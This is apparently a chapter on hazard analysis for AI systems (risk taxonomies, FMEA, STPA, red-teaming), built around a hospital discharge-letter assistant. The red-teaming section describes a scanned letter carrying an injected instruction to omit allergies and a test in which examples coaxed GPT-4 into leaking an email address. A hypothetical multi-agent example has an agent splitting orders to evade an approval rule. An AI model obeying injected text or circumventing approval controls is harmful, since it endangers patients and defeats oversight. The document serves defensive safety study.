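*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* bases its taxonomy on government and company policies instead of research. Researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line and without language models. They arranged the risks in four levels, with 314 categories at the most detailed level. They called the result a work in progress and promised updates, but the published taxonomy is still the one from 2024, and President Trump has since revoked one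 of its sources, the 2023 US executive order on AI.

A list built from prohibitions mostly contains what lawmakers and company lawyers worried about. AIR 2024 leaves out the companies' policies on dangerous capabilities because those guide release decisions rather than prohibit particular uses. Only six of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. The list also includes categories such as "subverting state power", which AIR 2024 itself associates with censorship in China.

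Still, AIR 2024 has helped find gaps in safety tests. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared three existing test collections with the taxonomy's 45 mid-level categories. The broadest collection, which combined eight earlier ones, covered 32 of the categories. None of the collections covered automated decision-making, although regulators in all three jurisdictions had addressed it. The researchers then wrote 5,694 prompts covering the whole taxonomy and scored models on how often they refused. A discharge assistant is supposed to answer, so a refusal score would not help the hospital find wrong drug lines.

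IBM's atlas grew out of a white paper by the company's AI ethics board. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) draws its risks from earlier research, real examples and experts, but does not describe a systematic search like MIT's. It sorts risks by whether they originate in training data and other inputs, in the use of the model, in its output, or in non-technical matters such as documentation. Each entry explains why the risk matters, and the atlas is linked to other taxonomies, including MIT's and AIR 2024. IBM maintains it alongside open-source tools, one of which uses a language model to identify the risks relevant to a described use.

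The choice of list matters a good deal for the wrong drug line. In MIT's repository, it fits under false information, overreliance and lack of robustness. IBM's atlas has hallucination, incomplete advice and over- or under-reliance, which are close to what the hospital needs. The nearest heading in AIR 2024 is advice in heavily regulated industries, which covers people using a model in place of a professional. None of the three would lead a team to the two unlabelled medicines lists, because that hazard is specific to one hospital's records.

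Large taxonomies are also harder to use. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that MIT's repository overwhelms anyone trying to define the scope of an audit and that 314 categories take too much work to apply. They also object that most taxonomies mix harms, the ways harms occur and their root causes, so an auditor cannot tell what to measure. They work for a company that sells audits and publishes a rival taxonomy with 70 subcategories, but the complaint about mixing is fair. IBM's atlas, for instance, lists missing documentation of training data alongside job losses. A hospital that copied such a list into its register would have to divide its attention between causes and consequences.

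### What AI companies could borrow

Koessler and Schuett compiled their list from IEC 31010 and from practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100 techniques. They were interested in catastrophes, such as several million deaths, and excluded techniques that covered only business losses, neglected rare disasters, dealt with human reliability in routine tasks, or came from hardware reliability. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that handle interactions, combine different people's knowledge and look ahead. They ended up with ten:

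| Technique | What it does | Advice to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomies | Sort risks into categories | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects anonymous expert estimates over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for risks in each | Recommended |
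| Fishbone method | Works back from a harm to its causes | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Shows how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Puts causes, consequences and controls in one diagram | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event changes the probability of another | Encouraged |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways that control of a whole system could fail | Encouraged |
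| Checklists | Ask standard questions about routine decisions | Encouraged |

The recommendations come with reservations. There is little evidence that the futures that people develop in scenario analysis actually happen. Taxonomies take a lot of work (one from Google DeepMind had 23 authors) and will still miss risks, so a company should keep at least two for catastrophic risks and review them every three to six months. Koessler and Schuett do not think all ten techniques together would be enough, and also want companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

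Koessler and Schuett excluded HAZOP and failure mode tables because these are hardware techniques that may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes. They also excluded SWIFT because it resembles the fishbone method, but this reason is less convincing. Both methods use structured questions, but SWIFT searches forwards from causes and the fishbone method searches backwards from effects, so they should find different hazards. The reasons for exclusion mostly don't apply to the hospital, where safety depends on people routinely checking drafts. Koessler and Schuett write that companies should reconsider the excluded techniques if their own staff come to do such work, for example by overseeing a dangerous AI system.

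Taxonomies are used more widely than the workshop techniques. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) repeat the review's advice on fishbones and taxonomies, but find that established techniques are still used comparatively little on the most capable models. Many companies' safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and look less systematically at where people will use it and with what access. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP among the strategies it carries over to systems built on language models, and other researchers have proposed organising hazard analysis by aspects of an AI system. These proposals don't show that companies have adopted the techniques.

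*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) notes that developers of products with machine learning rarely use traditional hazard analysis, which depends on experienced specialists and takes a long time. The cost of this expert labour is probably one reason. The paper proposes that language models do part of a system-theoretic analysis, with people checking the critical steps, which would make the search for hazards cheaper. However, a language model may share some blind spots with a similar model in the product it analyses, so the human checkers would need to add missing hazards as well as approve those the model finds.

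### Red-teaming and incident reports

Workshops and taxonomies identify hazards that people can imagine. Open-ended red-teaming can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted, because people try to make the actual system misbehave without following a fixed list of questions. The hospital might give a few doctors and a security specialist a week with the assistant and some invented records. They could try a 400-page record, notes in two languages, or a scanned letter containing an instruction to leave out the allergies. If one of these makes the assistant misbehave, the team has an example to reproduce and no longer has to argue about whether the hazard is real.

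A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the result depends on how hard the testers pushed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a public test of an early version of GPT-4 in which the tester tried to get the model to reveal a person's email address that was in the conversation. With no examples to follow, the model never did so, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded "no leak found" in the risk register. After one example of a model revealing such an address, it did so in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%.

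Well-known incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, contain failures that have already happened. If one hospital reports that its assistant mixed up two patients, other hospitals can identify that hazard without having to imagine it. Some reported incidents also involve circumstances that workshop participants would have dismissed as far-fetched.

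The databases are much worse for judging how common a failure is. Suppose that, across many hospitals, assistants write 5,000 wrong drug lines a year and mix up patients 10 times. Staff report every mix-up but only one wrong drug line in 500, because the rest look like ordinary slips. The database then contains 10 reports of each, although wrong drug lines were 500 times as common. More reports collected the same way would not help, because the bias comes from who reports and why. The bias can also make a well-monitored product look more dangerous than one nobody watches. The hospital's own count of errors avoids this bias if the hospital picks the drafts at random.

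### Whether the list can ever be complete

Critics of Rasmussen's reactor study objected that no one can prove a list of hazards is complete, and their objection applies to every technique here. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, accept this about their own catalogue. They designed it as a checklist to make oversights less likely, but they warn readers not to treat it as exhaustive and write that safety engineers can never reach absolute certainty. Ziosi and colleagues list unknown risks among the field's open problems.

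Given this objection, we cannot conclude that a system is safe because its register has no open entries. Searching is still useful, since a hospital that finds and fixes the unlabelled lists makes its patients safer even if it misses other hazards. In practice, what matters is how much a further search would find, and there is some evidence on this.

Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covered only eight of their 24 subdomains. If three frameworks each covered eight at random, together they would cover about 17. Real frameworks overlap more, because most include the popular risks and very few include the others. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another. A fourth framework may therefore help less than a different kind of search, such as a fishbone session with the nurses or a week of red-teaming.

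Comparing two searches also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, set up such a comparison in a clinic for patients on blood thinners. They examined the risks found by SWIFT and by a healthcare form of failure mode analysis, and checked both against risks found by looking back at past events. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one team finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

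*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 different hazards between them, so about ten remain. If only five hazards had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 240, and the hospital would have good reason to keep looking. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Two teams of doctors will find the same obvious hazards and overlook the same technical ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum, and a high one as a warning that many hazards have not been found.

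The other reply is to repeat the search for hazards after release. The hospital will learn from clinicians' corrections about errors that no workshop predicted. A new model, a new ward or a new group of patients is also a reason to go through the guidewords again. Koessler and Schuett also recommend continuous assessment for AI companies, starting before training. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

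Repeating the search for hazards helps least when nobody can undo the first failure, as with an attack using a new pathogen or a dangerous model whose weights the developer has already published. Preventing harm from these hazards depends mostly on the search before release, but they also have the fewest past incidents to learn from.

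## Listing and ranking the ways a system can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them in one exercise, so a hospital with fifty hazards on its register can see which to deal with first. It is the usual choice in radiotherapy, for instance, where 48 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used it.

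### The procedure

A failure mode is a way a part or step can fail to do its job, such as a bearing cracking. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual sequence for analyzing failure modes. The team breaks the system down into its functions, lists the failure modes of each, and identifies their causes and effects, first nearby and then on the whole system. It then gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for the severity of the effect (S), how often the failure occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D). A high detection score means that people will probably not notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000. The team acts on the failures with the highest numbers and then scores them again.

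The same fault can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which level of the system the team is examining. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a car industry example about an electric window. A small part inside the motor bends, which makes the motor sometimes connect the wrong coils, and the window then moves too slowly. At the hospital, a dropped decimal point leads to a wrong dose in the draft, which leads to an overdose. The team has to choose one level for its rows, or it will count one failure three times.

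With invented scores, part of the hospital's table might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician signs without reading | Twentieth letter of the shift | Any error in the draft goes out | None | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Draft lists a drug the ward stopped | Two unlabelled medicines lists | Patient bleeds again | Clinician reads the draft | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 |
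| Draft omits a new drug | Software cut off a long record | Treatment ends too early | Clinician reads the draft | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| Draft contains an invented drug dose | Model filled a gap in the record | Fatal overdose | Clinician reads the draft | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Draft gives the wrong appointment date | Record contains two dates | Patient misses a check-up | Clinician reads the draft | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

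If the hospital copies the medicines list from the pharmacy system, the occurrence score for the stopped drug might fall from 6 to 1 and its RPN from 270 to 45. The severity stays at 9, because a bleed would be just as dangerous. The team also has to add rows for failures the new design could introduce, such as a pharmacy list that lacks the drugs a patient buys without a prescription.

The rows are not all independent. Four of them rely on clinicians reading drafts, and the top row describes the failure of that control. If clinicians stopped reading drafts, the detection score for an invented dose might rise from 4 to 9, raising its RPN from 80 to 180. The scores for the other three would rise too. Each RPN is calculated separately, so the team has to notice this connection itself.

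### Why the two scores of 80 are not equal

Suppose an occurrence score of 2 means that one draft in 10,000 contains the error, a score of 5 means one in 500, and a detection score of 4 means that clinicians miss one error in ten. With 10,000 summaries a year, the hospital would send out one invented dose and 20 wrong appointment dates every ten years. Both failures have an RPN of 80, so the table ranks one possibly fatal overdose as no worse than 20 missed check-ups, although nobody at the hospital made that judgement.

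The judgement comes from multiplying ordinal scales, which rank things but do not show how far apart they are. An occurrence score of 5 is two and a half times a score of 2, but here the rate it stands for is 20 times as high. The severity scores imply that a death is two and a half times as bad as a missed check-up. If the team had scored the missed check-up 3 instead, the order of severity would be the same, but the second RPN would be 60 and the tie would disappear. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) conclude in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the multiplication is mathematically invalid for this reason.

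They also repeat four objections that Bowles made in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). The first is that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the highest below 1,000 is 900, so the distance between two RPNs means very little. Different combinations also produce the same number. There are 21 ways to get 80 and 24 ways to get 120.

Bowles's third objection is that a one-point change in a score can change the RPN by very different amounts. A failure scored 3 × 8 × 8 and another scored 8 × 3 × 8 both have an RPN of 192. Raising the severity by one point takes the minor failure to 256 and the serious one only to 216. A small disagreement about a minor failure can therefore reorder the list. Finally, comparing two RPNs requires stating how much a point on one scale is worth on another, but the method does not include this step.

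The ranking is fairly reliable at the top of the list, because an RPN above 700 requires all three scores to be 8 or more. It is less reliable in the middle, where teams set their cutoffs. Radiotherapy teams often treat an RPN of 125, which is a 5 on all three scales, as the start of high risk. A lethal, undetectable failure that the team thinks is extremely rare scores 10 × 1 × 10, or 100, and falls below that cutoff. This is a problem for generative AI, because the occurrence scores of rare, severe failures are mostly guesses.

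The car industry, which did much to spread the RPN, has moved away from it. The US Automotive Industry Action Group suggested in its FMEA manual (AIAG, 2008) that teams not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. A joint method with the German car industry's association (AIAG and VDA, 2019) replaced the RPN with a table that assigns every combination of scores a high, medium or low action priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. SAE International (2021) added the same method to its own FMEA standard. A high priority means the team must find an action or improve the controls, and a medium one means it should do so (Bioprocess Online, *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*).

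Action priorities avoid the RPN's false arithmetic, but they sort 1,000 combinations of scores into only three ratings, so quite different failures will still share a rating. They also rank what to do next rather than measure risk. An older rule is better at separating the hospital's two failures, which both have an RPN of 80. According to Quality Digest, car makers required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, a rule that would flag the invented dose but not the appointment.

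A hospital that has measurements does not need occurrence scores. In a study reported by TechTarget, physicians reviewed AI-written discharge summaries and found inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared model-written narratives with doctors' own for 100 randomly selected hospital stays in San Francisco. This design can also supply the human error rate. Converting a measured 2% to a score of 6 or 7 only loses information. Measured error rates and miss rates are real quantities, so the hospital could multiply them and keep the scores for failures it has never observed.

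### Whether two teams get the same answer

A ranking is also less useful if it depends on who was in the room. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two multidisciplinary teams, with 14 people in all, from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. The teams separately analysed the same process, the prescribing, administering and monitoring of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, sets out the results side by side:

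| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams did not agree on the five most important failures. Their lists were about the same length, so the fourfold difference in the totals reflects harsher scoring. The average failure scored about 23 on one team's list and 90 on the other's, so a fixed cut-off would have selected far more failures from the second list.

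The lists are also incomplete. Together the teams found about 83 different failures. The capture-recapture formula, which estimates a total from the overlap between two searches, gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147, which suggests that more than 60 were still missing. Shebl and colleagues then looked for some of these in the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

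The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the people who filed the reports mostly expected similar incidents about once a year. This is weaker evidence against the teams, because staff do not report every error. The experiment also included only two teams in one trust. Still, another pair would probably not do much better at scoring, since the scales leave so much to personal judgement. Shebl and colleagues consider FMEA useful for understanding a process but advise hospitals not to set priorities by it alone.

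I would not treat the two kinds of disagreement alike.

Each team found about 33 failures that the other had missed, which is a reason to run two teams and combine their lists. Where the teams' scores disagree, averaging them does not help, because the average of 23 and 90 is no more trustworthy than either score.

### FMEAs of generative AI

The few published FMEAs of generative AI show the same spread of opinion. In *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, Faught, Klages and colleagues considered a language model that would advise hospital physicists on policies and guidelines. Six physicists each listed ways it could fail, then independently scored the combined list. They found 22 failure modes, 14 of which had an RPN of at least 125. Eleven of the 22 each appeared on only one list, and only one failure mode, the model's limited ability to handle updated policies, appeared on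 all six.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, studied the problem closest to the hospital's own. Eight experts in Geneva listed 14 failure modes for model-written clinical summaries and replaced the usual scales with five-point ones. Reviewers then annotated 36 discharge summaries written by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, from the real records of four patients. After a second round, their agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures were present, and good on severity and detectability.

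That is much better than the antibiotic teams managed, but the task was easier. The reviewers looked for known failures in actual letters, whereas the antibiotic teams had to imagine failures and guess how often they would happen. A fixed list and real drafts therefore seem like a good way to make scoring more consistent, but scoring can still miss failures. Even if the 36 summaries were a random sample, a failure that appeared in none of them could still affect up to 8% of letters, or 800 a year at the hospital. The true uncertainty is larger because the summaries covered only four patients.

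*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) leaves out scores. Its table pairs each failure mode with typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. For unsupported statements, the signals include missing citations and contradictions with the source. The hospital could replace the detection score of 4 for an invented dose with the signal "a dose in the letter with no matching line in the record", which a programmer can turn into an automatic check.

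### Language models as members of the team

FMEA takes a lot of expert time. Westgard cites an estimate of 96 staff hours for a typical healthcare analysis, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight. Seven of the others were not completed because the participants had no time.

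In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could add to the failure modes that experts had found in the Radiation Planning Assistant. This web-based system outlines tumours and organs on scans and plans radiotherapy. Earlier teams had analysed it, and one had listed 290 failure modes. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers questioned four language models, each in their own way, and obtained 190 candidate failure modes.

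The team discarded 44 candidates as too vague, implausible or outside the system's workflow, and 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79 were not in the earlier analyses. The experts scored these by consensus without seeing the models' scores, and three had an RPN above 125. All three concerned people's responsibilities. In the highest-scoring one, at 360, users skip their quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, though they said their own procedures made it less likely.

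Nair and colleagues had no fresh human team for comparison, so their study does not show that language models are better than people at finding failures. "New" failures were those absent from the earlier lists, and a fresh human team might also have found many, as both antibiotic teams did. The people writing the prompts had at least three years' experience with the system, which may have contributed to the results. The study also does not estimate what the models missed, and nobody has yet acted on the three high-risk failures and measured whether patients were safer.

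The models' scores were much less useful than their suggestions. Their average RPN was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. The inflation was not uniform, so the models also ranked the failures differently from the experts. The concordance index, roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, was 0.53, while random ordering would give 0.5. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, which seems to overstate it.

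Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, described in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*. In seven documented tests, the chatbot suggested sensible safeguards but got details wrong every time, often by inventing references to guidelines. They also merged 728 failure modes from ten analyses into a shared database of 419. It shows users only each one's severity, because the occurrence and detection scores were too sparse and inconsistent to compare between hospitals. A team starting an FMEA can reasonably borrow failure modes from a model or a database, but it should do its own scoring.

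### When sound parts fail together

FMEA examines a system part by part, so it works best when a faulty part causes the failure. Younus and colleagues note that it often misses unexpected interactions between components and becomes speculative for technology without a history of failures. Both weaknesses matter for AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an empirical study, found that failures in agent software rarely stay within one component.

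For *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), Boston, Hanson and colleagues planted errors in some of 120 bundles of invented financial documents and ran an early-stage auditing system on the bundles 220 times. The monitors could not distinguish the bundles with planted errors from the clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together obscured everything else. One such defect appeared in every run. An FMEA of each part's own task would have concentrated on errors that nobody could yet measure.

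They also adapted FMEA to sort what the monitors found, replacing detection with exposure, or how widely a failure's effects spread. This makes sense because a monitor has already detected anything it reports. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking. The documents were synthetic and the system had known defects, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere.

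Several agents working together can fail even when each does its own job properly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describe six ways in which this can happen. "Governed" means that one organisation controls all the agents, so the list leaves out hostile outsiders. The examples are hypothetical:

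| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on another agent's mistake | One agent reads 10.5K as 105K on a chart, and others buy materials and book lorries for 105,000 units |
| Communication failure | Agents interpret a message differently | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that power is back to normal |
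| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a weakness | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of challenging it | A planning panel adopts the first agent's preference for social media |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a craze while another raises the price and kills demand |
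| Mixed motives | Agents pursue conflicting targets | An agent splits its orders into $9,999 lots to avoid an approval rule introduced by another |

In the substation example, the engineering agent's message is true and the publicity agent interprets it in an ordinary way. A team that examined either agent alone would find no failure to list in its table. The failure is in the handoff, which needs its own row, with "the receiver takes a technical word in its everyday sense" as a failure mode. The hospital could add a similar row for the point where the assistant's "stable" reaches a family doctor.

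Monoculture also undermines the usual argument for a backup. Suppose the hospital adds a second agent to check drafts, and in tests it catches 90% of the errors that staff have planted. If one draft in a hundred contains a serious error, the hospital might expect only one in a thousand, or ten a year, to reach a clinician with such an error. But if the checker uses the same model, it may misread the same abbreviation in the same record. If it misses 60% of the errors that the first agent actually makes, 60 bad drafts a year will reach a clinician.

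Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that the agents fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. Using a different model for the checker should help, but Reid and colleagues point out that models from different companies often share training data and design. The hospital can measure the problem by testing the checker on the first agent's real mistakes instead of planted ones.

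Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to judge severity, because it depends on what the agents do there. To estimate likelihood, they recommend starting with simulations and increasing the agents' exposure to real work in stages. A hospital might first run both agents on old records, then on current patients with the letters held back, and finally let clinicians sign the agents' output. At each stage, the hospital can add rows for combinations of failures that nobody would have listed by looking at one agent at a time.

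## Analysing people, software and organisation as one system

In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed an account of accidents that starts from cases in which every part works but the parts interact badly. She describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how a system's people, equipment and surroundings interact and doesn't belong to any single part. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) contrasts this with FMEA and fault trees, which treat an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of the people or things that should have kept the system within safe limits to control it.

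The hospital patient's bleeding can be explained as a chain of events. The record held two unlabelled lists, the model copied a stopped drug, the clinician missed the error, and the family doctor renewed the prescription. But the chain could equally start earlier, with a manager who raised the number of letters per shift once the assistant arrived. Who gets blamed depends largely on where the chain starts. An analyst who follows Leveson instead looks at everyone who could have kept the list correct, what they knew at the time and what they could do.

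Rismani and colleagues give the example of a model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The model could pass an accuracy audit and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted an imperfect alert too much or misread it. An audit of the model or its data alone would not reveal this hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions rather than a broken part. It cites Leveson but gives no count of accidents, and any count would depend on how investigators classify causes. The case for Leveson's approach requires only that some accidents begin this way and that part-by-part methods tend to miss them.

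### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier conclusion from similar observations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, he classified technologies by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or follow as they happen. Coupling is tight when a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are common. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds more interactions. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power.

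The hospital's process for handling letters is fairly complex but loosely coupled by Perrow's standard. A draft waits until somebody signs it, and a pharmacist who doubts a dose can ring the ward. If the hospital let the pharmacy's computer fill prescriptions straight from the draft, it would save time but lose the slack that lets people catch errors.

Leveson agrees with Perrow that interactions cause accidents, but she thinks designers can find many of the dangerous ones in advance and prevent them. Their disagreement about how much analysts can foresee is hard to settle with evidence. Perrow's theory doesn't predict an accident rate, so a plant that has run safely for forty years does not refute it. Leveson's view is also hard to refute, because after any accident an analyst can say that a more careful analysis would have found the cause.

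### From losses to a control diagram

Leveson and John Thomas turned her theory into a procedure called system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. A loss can involve anything a stakeholder values, so the hospital's list could include a patient's injury, a breach of privacy and the waste of doctors' time. They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss. This is narrower than ISO's "source of potential harm". The model's tendency to invent facts is a hazard under ISO's definition, but the STPA hazard would be that a signed letter contains a dose nobody prescribed.

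Analysts also draw a boundary around what the organisation can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this to a firm repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's house. The hospital controls its screens, rota and vendor contract, but not the model's training or how carefully a family doctor reads.

Next comes a diagram of who controls what. A controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that makes decisions. It acts on a controlled process and receives feedback from it. Every controller has a way of deciding (the control algorithm) and a picture of the thing it controls (the process model), which may be wrong. A simplified version for the hospital, written as a table, looks like this:

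| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model | Releases an update | Test scores, customers' complaints |
| Hospital's software team | The assistant | Turns it on for a ward; sets the letter template | Monthly error counts |
| Consultant | The junior doctor | Sets the rota; sets the deadline for letters | A list of late letters |
| Junior doctor | The letter | Edits, signs or rejects a draft | The draft, and the record if the doctor opens it |
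| Family doctor | The patient's treatment | Renews or changes a prescription | The letter, the patient's symptoms |

The diagram already shows two problems. The consultant learns which letters were late but not which were wrong, so any pressure on the junior doctor is to work faster. The hospital also gets no feedback from the family doctor, who is the person most likely to notice a strange dose.

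### One signature, worked through

Suppose a patient arrived taking 5 mg of a heart drug a day, and the draft letter says 10 mg. The consultant may have doubled the dose on the ward, or the model may have misread a line. The two cases look identical on the screen, and the junior doctor has to decide whether to sign the letter.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the signature, the analysts would fill in the four slots like this:

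| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The doctor does not sign the letter although the ward has changed the dose and the patient has gone home | The family doctor has only the old dose |
| Taken when dangerous | The doctor signs although the draft's dose differs from the one the ward prescribed | The letter contains a dose that nobody prescribed |
| Wrong time or order | The doctor signs before the consultant has confirmed the new dose | The letter contains a dose that the consultant then changes |
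| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because signing is a single act | – |

Each entry names the controller, the action, how the action is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter most because they can make a normally desirable action unsafe. For example, the hospital nearly always wants the doctor to sign the draft, and signing is unsafe only when the two doses differ.

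The analysts then write loss scenarios, which explain how a letter could go out with the wrong dose after a competent doctor has signed it. The doctor may believe that the assistant copies doses from the pharmacy system, as the old letter template did, when the model actually writes them (a wrong process model). The screen may show the draft without the prescribed dose beside it (missing feedback). The doctor may have learned to check drug names and skim the numbers, because the numbers in early drafts were right. Or the doctor may do everything properly and correct the dose to 5 mg, but the software may still send the uncorrected version.

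Safety requirements follow from the scenarios. The software must display the pharmacy's dose next to the draft's dose and block signing until the doctor has resolved any difference. It must send the exact version the doctor signed. The software team must tell doctors which parts of the letter the model writes. A tester can check the two software requirements in an afternoon, but could not do the same for a requirement that doctors take adequate care.

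The hospital's FMEA table listed this problem as "clinician signs without reading", with a detection score of 9, which suggests closer supervision. The STPA version suggests changing the screen instead, because a doctor who reads every word of the draft still cannot tell whether 10 mg is right.

### Both methods on the same image generator

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems. They held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight industry experts who had developed or evaluated such systems. They then applied both methods at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for prompts and images, and using the finished tool, with a film-maker's storyboard as the example.

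| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text removes new English words | The responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late |
| Combining model and filters | 14 | 16 | Generating an image takes too long | New prompt filters are not ready when the product launches |
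| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 | The artist cannot enter prompts in their native language | The client gives the film-maker the requirements late |

Both methods identified a problem with the filter that deletes new English words. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed publicly for image generators. It matters because new words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists would then find that the tool did not recognise those words. FMEA covered how each of the six data filters might remove too little or too much. STPA gave less detail about individual filters but also covered interactions between teams. At the second stage, for instance, it suggested that the product team might set the model up badly because the team never saw the results from the image filter.

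The totals are equal, at 47 each, but they are weak evidence of which method finds more. The researchers describe the second- and third-stage lists as non-exhaustive, and they narrowed the work as they went. At the storyboard stage they applied FMEA only to entering prompts, generating images and choosing among them, leaving out the later steps of sharing the storyboard with the client and using the client's feedback. An FMEA of those steps might have found some of the client problems that STPA found.

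The first author also led all six analyses, using the same interviews, so ideas could easily carry over from one method to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the artists and developers supplied information without taking part in the analysis. The study has no independent list of real failures, so it cannot show what both methods missed. The researchers do acknowledge that the analyses did not cover the inside of the image model, which they could not readily divide into components or draw as a control structure. They also see this as an advantage, since they found all these problems without any details of the model.

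They recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because relationships between teams and systems are harder to change late in a project than individual steps. That seems right for the hospital too. It can reword a template in a day, but it needs an agreement with every practice in the area to give family doctors a way to report wrong doses.

### PHASE and opaque models

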